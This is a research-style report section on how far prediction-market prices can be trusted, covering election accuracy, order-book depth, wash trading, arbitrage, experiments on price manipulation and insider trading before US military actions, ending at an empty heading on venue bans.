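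Fan and colleagues applied the same method to 338 deadline series on geopolitical conflicts. They measured separately how much the prices improved on a simple forecast in predicting whether an event would happen and when. Only about an eighth of the improvement was in predicting the date, and the range of plausible values for that part includes zero. For 50 events with suitable series, prices one day before the event typically implied a date more than two weeks too late, or no date at all.

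They also looked at 208 unscheduled events that did happen, such as strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic talks. Where the main contract was already trading a day before the first report, its price was 50 cents or more for 56% of events. The same was true of all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group. The lower share makes these prices a poor early warning, but it isn't evidence of bad calibration. Contracts at 30 cents should resolve Yes 30% of the time, so a sample limited to events that happened will include some contracts with low prices.

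Reading the whole series of contracts makes near-term warnings more reliable. When the series implied at least a 50% chance of an event within seven days, the event followed 44.5% of the time. When a single contract with a deadline at least a week away reached 50 cents, the event followed within seven days only 24.1% of the time. However, the series produced fewer warnings and caught only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for single contracts.

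The timing of a vote in Congress may be more predictable than that of a military strike but less predictable than that of a central-bank decision, since leaders often announce votes in advance but can cancel them.

### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Elections are the clearest test of political prices, and the results have led to some confusion about what accuracy means. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, prices were on the right side of 50 cents for 93% of contracts on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

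These percentages are weak evidence of which venue has better traders, because Polymarket listed many contracts on oddities that are hard to predict, such as exact winning margins or words in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy after Clinton and Huang controlled for contract type, although PredictIt was still more accurate. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

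In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesperson Jack Such objected that the proper test is calibration and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that test. Calibration is the right test, because perfectly calibrated contracts at 60 cents would still be on the wrong side 40% of the time. But two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sports, where prices are well calibrated, so Kalshi's prices could be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for politics.

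Clinton replied that accuracy was less important to the paper than its finding that venues priced the same presidential outcome differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If the venues were responding to the same news, their prices should have moved together. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not sum to $1. Price changes on Polymarket also tended to reverse the next day, which suggests that traders were overreacting.

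Other evidence on the 2024 race is more favourable. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. Price discovery here roughly means which platforms' prices reflect new information first. The two findings are compatible, because Polymarket's price may have absorbed news before the others did and still have contained a lot of day-to-day noise.

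In the 2026 midterms, traders correctly expected Democrats to win both chambers of Congress. They missed some individual races, including the South Carolina Senate race, which the Democrat Annie Andrews won, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Reuters also quotes an unnamed source who put the accuracy of Polymarket's forecasts at about 98%. That figure means little unless we know which contracts it covers and when the prices were recorded. Earlier in the year, results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had surprised traders, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

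*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) is a more careful comparison by Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions from people with strong track records. It compares their forecasts with Polymarket's for 16 Senate races on the day before the election, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (lower is better). Good Judgment's forecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. With a Republican win there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

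The company was grading its own product, and 16 races on one night are a small sample. South Carolina accounts for about a third of Polymarket's score, because Polymarket gave Andrews only a 26% chance. Good Judgment's forecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in several close races, which helped their score on a night when Democrats did well. Still, the results are in line with Le's findings. Polymarket gave the Democratic favourites in Ohio and Michigan chances of 74% and 75%, Good Judgment gave them 85% and 84%, and both candidates won.

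How well prediction markets compare with polls depends on how close the election is. Williams (2026) reports in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets largely did better than late polls at picking the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. Markets did better only near Election Day, when the polls and forecasts were out of date. If the same holds for legislation, a price will be most useful in the last days before a vote, when news arrives faster than analysts can update their forecasts.

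## Checking whether enough trading stands behind a price

Calibration figures describe thousands of contracts at once, so they can't show whether one contract's price comes from hundreds of traders or from a single stale order. Four measures help tell these cases apart.

| Measure | What it counts | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Shares traded so far, or the money paid for them | How much interest the contract has attracted | Whether anyone is trading now |
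| Open interest | $1 for each pair of Yes and No shares that traders still hold | How much money depends on the ruling | Whether the holders still follow the news |
| Depth | Standing orders near the current price | How large an order the price can absorb | Whether those orders will survive the next piece of news |
| Spread | The gap between the best bid and the best asking price | The cost of trading a few shares immediately | How many shares are available at those prices |

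Volume is the figure people quote most, and it depends heavily on how they count. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Polymarket's total for the 2024 presidential election was $3.7 billion with each share counted as a dollar, but traders paid only $2.0 billion for the shares. Adding up the raw blockchain records also overstates volume, because some records list Polymarket's own routing accounts as the trader. For November 2022 to April 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) gives a total of $60.9 billion with those records and $28.6 billion without them.

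### How $280 can double a price

Suppose the order book for Yes on a minor bill looks like this, and the last trade was at 10 cents.

| Bids for Yes | Shares wanted | Offers of Yes | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 500 | 10 cents | 400 |
| 5 cents | 600 | 12 cents | 500 |
| 4 cents | 1,000 | 15 cents | 600 |
| | | 18 cents | 500 |
| | | 20 cents | 1,000 |

Suppose a buyer wants shares immediately and accepts the listed prices. The 400 shares at 10 cents cost $40, the 500 at 12 cents cost $60, and the next two batches cost $90 each. For $280, the buyer has bought all 2,000 shares offered below 20 cents, and buying one more raises the last traded price to 20 cents.

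| "Probability" taken from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Last trade | 10% | 20% |
| Midpoint of best bid and best offer | 8% | 13% |
| Best bid | 6% | 6% |

A reporter could write that the odds had doubled, even though nobody else was willing to pay more than 6 cents. Other traders would soon post cheaper offers in a busy contract, but the price might stay at 20 cents for days in a quiet one.

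The buyer paid 14 cents a share on average, so the 10-cent price was not available for an order of that size. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of automated trading strategies, also warns about thin order books on Polymarket.

Pushing the price down would cost about seven times as much as the purchase above, for roughly the same number of shares. A trader who thinks 6 cents is too high and has no Yes shares to sell must buy No shares at 94, 95 and 96 cents. Clearing the three bids takes 2,100 No shares and $2,000. Low prices are therefore easier to push up than down, whether or not anyone is trying to move them.

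### What real order books look like

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) analysed Polymarket's order books over 52 days in early 2026, using the 100 busiest contracts and 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades. For contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, the typical spread was 4% of the price, or 2 cents on a 50-cent contract. Below 10 cents, it was about 18% of the price. That is less than a cent on a 5-cent contract, but still large for a reader trying to tell a 4% risk from a 6% one.

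For contracts priced between 30 and 40 cents, the typical spread was about 9 cents, or 26% of the price. That figure is based on only 21 contracts, and their spreads varied widely.

The best bid and best offer together held about 14% of the shares on the first ten price levels, so someone who looks only at the best prices misses most of the depth. Dubach estimates that a contract with ten times the volume of an otherwise similar one has only about 2.6 times the depth. Nearness to the deadline made no difference to depth once Dubach had accounted for volume, price and how long the contract had been open.

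Fewer than ten of the 600 contracts were about politics. Qin and Yang cover far more political contracts, and they estimate that crossing the spread in a typical one costs about 1.5 cents a share, which is close to the cost in sports contracts and twice the cost in crypto contracts.

A thinly traded contract can still have an accurate price. Qin and Yang found that contracts with wider spreads had smaller forecasting errors, and suggest that obscure contracts attract specialists. The errors may also have been smaller because those contracts covered easier questions, since Qin and Yang's measure of error falls when outcomes are nearly certain. Clinton and Huang likewise found no gain in accuracy from heavier trading among similar contracts in 2024. Low depth still makes a price imprecise and dependent on whoever traded last.

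### Most contracts barely trade

Of the 802,863 Polymarket contracts in Mahrous and Di Pietro's study, the top 1% accounted for 62.4% of trading volume and the top 10% for 88.6%. The median contract had a lifetime volume of $3,542, compared with a mean of $84,404, and nearly a third of contracts never reached $1,000. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which groups related contracts into events, found almost the same concentration, with 64.0% of volume in the top 1% of events.

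Political contracts trade more, but their volume is spread even less evenly. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a study by the anti-corruption research group ACDC, reports that the average political contract had $806,346 in volume and the median had $26,521. The Clarity Act contract traded more than that median in a single day in August, so although its daily trading looked small, it traded far more than the typical political contract.

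In Le's data, the median political contract on Kalshi had 127 trades, more than in any other category. Across all topics on Kalshi, the largest 0.15% of trades made up about 15% of contracts traded, so one or two large orders can account for much of a contract's volume.

The number of people behind a price may be small too. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* reports that 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. In Dubach's sample, the orders waiting in a typical contract's book were about as spread out as if 32 equally active wallets had posted them, and in the most concentrated contract, as if about three had. If one of the largest traders in a contract like that stops trading, there may be no serious bid left.

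### Wash trading

Some of the volume comes from wash trades, which US law prohibits. In a wash trade, one person or a group working together takes both sides, so volume rises but nobody's overall position changes. Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, reported that two crypto research firms had found extensive wash trading on Polymarket a week before the presidential election.

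Sirolly and colleagues describe a contract on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Eleven days after the election, two wallets passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, which added about 656,000 shares to the volume. Those two wallets and a third accounted for 57% of the shares traded in that contract.

Very cheap shares make this easier. In a contract on Germany's next coalition, one wallet repeatedly sold and rebought about 12,000 shares at 0.1 to 0.2 cents each. It traded 6.7 million shares for roughly $10,000, but Polymarket would show this as $6.7 million.

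Polymarket users could open as many wallets as they liked and, until 2026, paid no trading fees. Many also expected the company to give active traders a new token, so they had a reason to look active.

To estimate how common this was, Sirolly and colleagues used every trade on Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to October 2025. Fast trading firms also open and close positions all day, so the method looks at whom each wallet trades with:

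1. Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, the proportion of its trading that was in contracts where it closed out its position at least once.
2. Its new score is half the starting score plus half the average score of its trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.
3. A trade counts as probable wash trading if both wallets score above a cut-off, which varies by contract between 0.80 and 0.99.

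A market maker that always closes out its positions starts with a score of 1. If its customers' scores average 0.3, its score falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, which is below any cut-off. A wallet that trades only with other wash traders keeps a score near 1.

The method flagged nearly 25% of all volume, including 17% for contracts on elections, 12% for other politics, 45% for sports and 3% for crypto. The flagged share of weekly volume fell from almost 60% in December 2024 to under 5% in May 2025, then rose to about 20% that October. For election contracts, it reached 95% in one week in March 2025.

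These numbers are estimates, and nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. The method can also miss cases, as it did with the German one at the paper's preferred settings. Dubach used a much narrower test in early 2026, counting only trades that a wallet made with itself or that two wallets quickly reversed. Such trades made up 1% of trading in the median contract and 22% in the worst. The two results are compatible, because Dubach's test misses longer chains of wallets and covers a later period. Polymarket also introduced fees between January and March 2026, which made wash trading more expensive, so the 12% for politics may not apply to current contracts.

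A 12% overstatement would hardly matter to someone judging a contract with $1 million in volume, but the overstatement for a single contract may be far above the average, as it was for the Pennsylvania one. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Wash trading can also distort the last-trade price. In a contract on an American football award, linked wallets traded Yes at 5.1 cents, then 1.6, then 5.6 within 15 minutes, with no outside trades in between.

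Outsiders can't run this kind of analysis on Kalshi because its public trade records don't identify users, as *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes.

### Arbitrage within one venue

Arbitrage means buying and selling equivalent things at different prices for a guaranteed profit. It is the main thing that keeps prices consistent with one another. If exactly one of three candidates will win, and their Yes shares cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and collect $1.

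The trader has to pay the asking prices, though, and sites often display the midpoints between bids and asking prices. Suppose there are only two candidates. One has a bid of 50 cents and an asking price of 54 cents, and the other has a bid of 44 cents and an asking price of 48 cents. The midpoints add up to 98 cents, but buying both shares costs $1.02. Rahman and colleagues call such sums a misunderstanding rather than a market failure. The use of midpoints may explain some of the days in 2024 when the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to $1.

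*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looked for arbitrage in 17,218 Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. It found an apparent opportunity between the Yes and No prices in 7,051 of them, with a typical profit of about 60 cents on the dollar.

The study's method probably created many of these apparent opportunities. It set a share's price to zero after about two and a half hours without a trade. If Yes had just sold for 40 cents and No had not traded all afternoon, the pair would seem to cost 40 cents. That would also explain why the two prices in every gap added up to less than $1, never more.

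The study's estimate of profits that traders actually made, about $40 million, is more credible because it uses completed trades. Nearly three-quarters came from events with several outcomes, like the three-candidate example. The estimate probably still overstates arbitrage, because it combines an account's trades over about an hour. It would count a market maker who bought Yes at 48 cents and No at 49 half an hour later, even though the market maker risked a price change in between. Even a deliberate arbitrageur takes some risk, because the orders are separate and one may fill without the other.

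### Why two venues can disagree for months

Arbitrage is much weaker between venues. Gebele and Matthes used language models, with human checks, to look for matches among 102,275 non-sports events on ten venues from 2018 to August 2025. About 6% had an equivalent or closely related contract on another venue. Prices for the most heavily traded matches typically stayed 2–4% apart, even after estimated trading costs. Often the price on one venue was higher for almost the whole life of the contract.

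Differing rules explain some of this. Suppose Yes on a bill costs 18 cents on Polymarket, where the president must sign it, and 21 cents on Kalshi, where it only has to become law. Buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi costs 97 cents and pays $1 unless the bill becomes law without a signature, in which case both shares lose. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected payout is 98 cents, so 2 cents of the 3-cent gap come from the differing rules, not mispricing.

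Having to lock up money can explain more of the gap. A Yes share on one venue can't cancel a No share on another, so the trader has to hold both until they resolve. If a government bond pays 4% a year, the trade beats the bond only when the gap is more than 0.3 cents with a month to go, 3.8 cents with a year, or 7.5 cents with two years. A gap of 3 cents on next year's legislation could therefore persist even if everyone could see it.

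Gebele and Matthes mostly blame these two obstacles. That seems too strong for shorter contracts. Most of the events they matched lasted only weeks, and the interest lost in that time is well under a cent.

In the 2024 presidential election, the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket prices averaged about 3 cents before election night and sometimes reached 7. Polymarket paid out when the news networks called the race, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. For a trade made two weeks before the vote and held until January 20, a 3-cent profit on 97 cents is a return of about 13% a year, well above a bond's. Other obstacles must have mattered too, such as the ban on Americans using Polymarket, which meant few people could legally trade on both. Some of the smaller gaps may also have been impossible to exploit, because the study behind these figures used midpoint prices and typical spreads rather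 than the actual orders available.

### When to quote a range

A single percentage is too precise if several of these are true (the cut-offs are rough judgements):

- The spread is wider than 5 cents, or wider than a quarter of the price.
- An order of less than $1,000 would move the price by 5 cents.
- The last trade is older than the latest important news.
- The last trade and the midpoint differ by more than 3 cents.
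- Volume is many times open interest, or most of it was at prices below 1 cent or above 99. Either can be a sign of wash trading, though fast trading firms also raise the first ratio.
- The displayed prices of outcomes that exclude one another add up to much more or less than $1.

The range runs between the furthest prices that buy and sell orders of 1,000 shares would reach. In the order book above, a buyer would pay 10 cents each for the first 400 shares, 12 cents for the next 500 and 15 cents for the last 100. A seller would get 6 cents each for the first 500 and 5 cents for the rest. The range is therefore 5 to 15 cents, wider than the spread of 6 to 10 cents.

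The next step is to correct both ends of the range for calibration and resolution risk. With Le's slope for Polymarket political contracts more than a month from closing, 5 to 15 cents becomes about 4% to 13%. If another venue has a contract with an equivalent rule, the range should also include that contract's price. If the order book can't fill 1,000 shares in both directions, it is better not to quote a probability.

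A writer who cites a price needs to save a copy of the order book at the time, because Polymarket's blockchain records show only completed trades. The writer could then report: "On March 3, orders on Polymarket implied a chance of roughly 4% to 13%, in a contract with little trading."

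## Recognising trades meant to move a price, and trades by insiders

A contract's price can jump 10 cents on a day without news. The buyer may have done better research than everyone else, may want newspapers to report a higher number, may be insuring against a loss, or may have read a classified memo. The public record of the trade looks much the same in each case, but how far an outsider should revise their estimate depends on the buyer's reason for trading.

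| Why someone buys Yes | Effect on the price | What it means for the chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from a view: the buyer thinks the share is too cheap | Moves it towards the buyer's belief | Probably somewhat higher, if the buyer's judgement is good |
| Activist trading: the buyer wants people to see a higher price | Moves it towards the buyer's target | Nothing |
| Hedging: the event would cost the buyer money elsewhere | Can push it above the buyer's own belief | Possibly a little lower than the price |
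| Private knowledge: the buyer knows something the public doesn't | Moves it towards the truth | Higher, perhaps much higher |

Hedging misleads readers the least, because the direction of the error is easy to guess. Suppose a chip exporter would lose $1 million if Congress banned its sales, and thinks a ban has a 20% chance of passing. It might pay 23 cents for Yes shares, treating the extra 3 cents as an insurance premium. If speculators sell it all the shares it wants at 20 cents, the price stays there, but if many exporters hedge and few people want to sell to them, the price can stay slightly too high.

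### The argument that manipulators improve prices

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people who try to distort a prediction market will usually make it more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalises the argument. A manipulator buys at prices that are too high or sells at prices that are too low, so anyone who knows the true value can profit by trading against them. The prospect of profit leads more people to do research, and their trades add information that the price would otherwise lack.

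Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard model of trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one informed trader faces a crowd whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value, and the informed trader's expected profit is

profit = ½ × (variability of the crowd's orders) × (uncertainty about the value)

Doubling the variability of the crowd's orders doubles the informed trader's profit. It doesn't by itself change the accuracy of the price, because the informed trader also trades twice as much. Accuracy improves only if the larger profit pays for research that nobody would otherwise have done. A manipulator whose aims are hard to predict adds to the variability. If traders know that manipulators tend to push the price up, they allow for the average push, so on average the manipulation has no effect on the price.

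The argument therefore holds only if other traders know roughly how hard manipulators push and in which direction. There must also be information worth finding, and traders with enough money to act on it. These are reasonable assumptions for a presidential election, but not for a contract on an obscure bill, where correcting the price might earn someone $200.

Hanson's *Overcoming Bias* post "Rah Price Manipulators" answers the writer Matthew Yglesias, who had objected that coal and oil companies could afford to lose money distorting a market on climate change. Hanson concedes that a particular manipulator's purchases raise the price if other traders think the buyer might know something. The improvement in accuracy he claims is an average over all the manipulators who might have turned up. That average is relevant to deciding whether to set up a market, but it offers little assurance about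 the price on any particular day.

### What happened in the laboratory

Early experiments supported Hanson's view. In one that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for this, so the manipulation failed.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, objected that manipulators in the earlier experiments bore their own trading losses, which a rich and determined manipulator might not care about. They designed a market to favour the manipulators. The asset was worth either 100 or 0, and each ordinary trader got a hint that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the trading and then invested according to which outcome they thought likely. The manipulators knew the true outcome and earned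 money only from the amounts forecasters invested in the wrong outcome.

These manipulators succeeded. Prices contained no information about the outcome, and inexperienced forecasters tended to back the wrong one. The bids and offers that nobody had accepted were still informative, which is another reason to look at the order book as well as the last trade. Deck and colleagues ran only one trading session for each version of the market, so their experiment shows that a well-funded manipulator can make prices uninformative, but it can't tell us how often this would happen.

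Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, added people who had to act on the prices. After watching eight traders, four "managers" voted on a policy. Choosing the one that fitted the true state of the world earned each of them 400 points, choosing wrongly cost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. If q is the chance that the prices point to the right policy, following them beats the status quo when

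400q − 400(1 − q) > 100, which means q > 62.5%.

Without manipulators, prices pointed to the right policy more than 90% of the time. With manipulators, this fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present, and to 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present. Following the prices was therefore still the best choice on average, but managers often didn't, and they earned less than if they had ignored the market. Even when there were no manipulators, managers who suspected them gave up 37% of what they could have gained, so warning decision-makers about manipulation can itself do harm.

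### Attempts to move election prices

On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the betting exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that the effect on the price was statistically undetectable five minutes after the selling began. The effect of a smaller attack in September lasted about 45 minutes.

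Rhode and Strumpf also studied the New York election betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. The parties accused each other of betting to make their candidates look strong. Prices typically returned to near their old level within days of a suspected manipulation attempt. Rhode and Strumpf also placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, during the 2000 presidential race. Their bets made up about 2% of the trading, and prices usually recovered within hours.

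A short-lived attack can still achieve its purpose. The October 2004 attack involved about $20,000 and was reported in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf accept that the attack worked if the trader wanted press coverage.

In 2012 one trader held a price in place for much longer. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed every trade on the presidential winner at Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland. One of the 6,300 accounts bet on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama throughout the campaign, and lost $6.9 million. In the last two weeks, that account supplied a third of the money bet on Romney.

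On the afternoon of Election Day 2012, Intrade's order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at around 29% and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at around 70%. Both far outnumbered the orders on the other side of their markets. As results came in, Obama's price rose at the rival exchange Betfair but hardly moved on Intrade, where one trader spent more than $375,000 holding it down for 90 minutes that evening. When the trader withdrew at 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly jumped to match Betfair's.

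Rothschild and Sethi considered three motives. A trader who simply believed Romney would win could have made the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans found Betfair hard to use. Someone hedging against a Romney win would have needed investments that lost money when his chances rose. A bet against the stock market would have done so in 2004, when share prices rose with the Republican candidate's chances, but that pattern didn't hold in 2012. They think the most likely motive was to keep up donations, morale and turnout by making the race look closer. They can't prove this, and they doubt the attempt worked, because people noticed at the time that the prices differed from Betfair's.

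A similar suspicion arose in October 2024, when four Polymarket accounts put about $30 million on Donald Trump. Polymarket investigated, found no evidence of manipulation, and said the accounts belonged to a French citizen with a background in finance who was betting on a personal view of the election. The trader, who used the name Théo, told the Wall Street Journal about commissioning polls that asked people how they thought their neighbours would vote. Théo had also spread the purchases over several accounts because other traders withdrew their offers when they saw a big buyer.

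If true, that detail is better evidence than the company's conclusion, since Polymarket had an obvious interest in finding that its prices had not been manipulated. Someone betting on a view wants to buy as much as possible while moving the price as little as possible, whereas a manipulator wants the opposite. By that test, Théo looks like an ordinary speculator, but the Romney buyer does not, because that trader publicly displayed huge orders at a single price. Betting heavily on one side is weak evidence of manipulation, because 87% of the traders on Intrade never switched sides.

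Théo's motive mattered less to people reading the price than the press coverage suggested. Whether or not Théo was sincere, one person's money was raising a price that newspapers reported as the judgement of a crowd. Trump's win made Théo rich, but it doesn't show that the price was right in October.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

In case studies of manipulation, nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem with an experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone.

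Manifold's users bet with mana, a currency they could not turn back into dollars but could convert into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move, so moving each price cost the equivalent of $2 at most. They also left out markets with fewer than ten traders.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push undone |
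|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved. Among those still open, the gap was 5.9 points, so more than half of a $2 distortion remained after 60 days.

Other traders corrected the error faster in some markets than in others. The next table shows how much of the push they had undone after a week. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the feature had no effect.

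| Feature of the market | Undone with the feature | Undone without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| The same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| More traders than the typical market | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| More comments than the typical market | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| More total volume than the typical market | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

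Most of these differences are only weakly established, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign the features at random. But the Metaculus result has a plausible explanation. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders treat the price partly as evidence, so a push changes their beliefs as well as the price. The more they rely on the price, the less of the push they undo, and if they rely on it completely, they undo none. An outside forecast gives them another number to compare with the price. Recent trading seems to help more than total volume, which fits the fact that someone has to be watching the market now to undo a push.

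A follow-up experiment used markets in a Manifold currency that people could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices of 110 of these markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. Six days later, when data for the full sample ended, prices were still higher in the Yes group than in the No group. The effect faded somewhat faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because the markets were busier, but the sample was too small to be sure.

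These results can be reconciled with Rhode and Strumpf's. A 44-point crash in a presidential market is obviously wrong, and many people are watching for a chance to profit from it, whereas a 5-point change in a quiet market looks like somebody's opinion. Manifold also sets its prices by a formula, so a push stays until someone trades against it. On Kalshi or Polymarket, new offers can bring the price back without a trade, so the same push might fade sooner. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect pushes to last longer in very large markets, because undoing them would cost more. Nobody has tested either possibility experimentally.

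None of this research documents activist trading in contracts on AI policy. The closest case is Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which included many markets on AI, but there the researchers did the manipulating. The other studies covered elections and artificial laboratory assets, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such trading hasn't happened. A lobbying group or an AI company could have a motive, since a high price on a bill might help it raise money or persuade a wavering senator that the bill would pass anyway. The cost would be small, because a few hundred dollars can double the last traded price of a thinly traded contract.

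### Traders who can bring about the outcome

Some traders can cause the event they are betting on, so they don't need to forecast it. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words that people had bet would come up, including "Bitcoin" and "staking". Armstrong presented it as a joke, but anyone who had bet that those words wouldn't come up lost money.

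*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) shows how badly this can affect a price when only a few people decide the outcome. In the paper's model, two people, Alice and Bob, each vote 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average of the two votes. The price starts at 50 cents. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote.

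Once Alice has pushed the price above 50 cents, she does best by voting 1, whatever she privately believes. In one version of the model, if Bob then trades, he makes the most money by buying and voting 1 when the price is below 75 cents, and by selling and voting 0 when it is above. So when Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops at exactly 75 cents, which leaves him just enough profit to go along with her. The price then shows how they will vote, but not how confident either of them was.

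Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes honestly if he almost certainly won't trade, and Alice's price is then a genuine forecast of the average vote. The chance that he trades must be very small, since even a 5% chance produces the collusive result in one of their examples.

A committee chair may decide alone whether a bill gets a hearing, while no one has that much control over a vote of 435 representatives. Outcomes are easier to manipulate when a market has a deadline, because the trader only has to change the date of an event. Suppose a market pays $1 per Yes share if an agency publishes a draft rule by June 30. An official who controls the timing could buy 50,000 Yes shares at 10 cents, release the draft on June 30 instead of July 1, and make $45,000. Few people outside the agency would notice, and the price would look accurate afterwards.

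Someone can also tamper with the source that decides a contract. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance on a town shortly before a Polymarket contract on its capture resolved, the news site 404 Media reported. Contracts that depend on a single map, web page or news story are the most exposed to this. (On Polymarket, UMA voters who hold positions can also influence the ruling directly.)

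### Trading before US action in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation called Absolute Resolve. On April 23, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army, with using classified information about the operation to make $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades. According to Nechepurenko, this was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

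Nechepurenko also describes six new wallets that made about $1.2 million by buying Yes shares for as little as 10 cents in the hours before a strike involving Iran. Nechepurenko dates the trades to Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, but that date is probably wrong, because the trades closely match a case that the blockchain analysts at Bubblemaps reported after the US strike of February 28, 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that the buyers had inside information.

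These trades gave outsiders very little warning. If the buyers could still get shares for 10 cents within hours of the strike, the price was badly wrong until almost the last moment. Insiders make the most money when the price reflects the least information, so they have every reason to avoid revealing what they know while they buy.

Researchers have tried to estimate how common such trading is. Nechepurenko compares two attempts:

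- Mitts and Ofir looked for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets on one side of a contract. They flagged about 210,000 combinations of a wallet and a contract, with total profits of $143 million. That comes to an average of about $680 each, which suggests that many of the flagged bets were not based on state secrets. Because profit was one of the criteria, the method also picks up people who were merely lucky.
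- Gómez-Cram and colleagues used 1.72 million accounts. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times with the direction of its bets chosen at random, and classed 3.14% of accounts as winning too often for chance. This tests for skill, which can come from careful reading of public news. Separately, they flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders because they were new, bet on one event and then went quiet. One of these had made exactly the profit named in the Van Dyke indictment, but nobody knows how many of the others were innocent.

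A different method measures how much of the news was already in a contract's price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, uses the score

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 just before the news and resolves Yes, the score is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. A high score could mean that insiders had been buying or that good analysts predicted the event.

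The method produced a score for only 88 of 12,708 contracts on military action, regulation and company announcements, and only 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. For the contract on US forces entering Iran by April 30, the score was 11% when the time was taken from news articles and −33% when it was based on the contract's resolution.

Unclear contract rules make insider trades harder to recognise. In Nechepurenko's list of 32 contracts with publicly reported insider cases, 14 had rules with terms, such as "strike" and "custody", that were too ambiguous to give the event a precise time. Of the reported cases, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date, which is also how venues usually write contracts on bills.

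### The venues' bans, and what they cost

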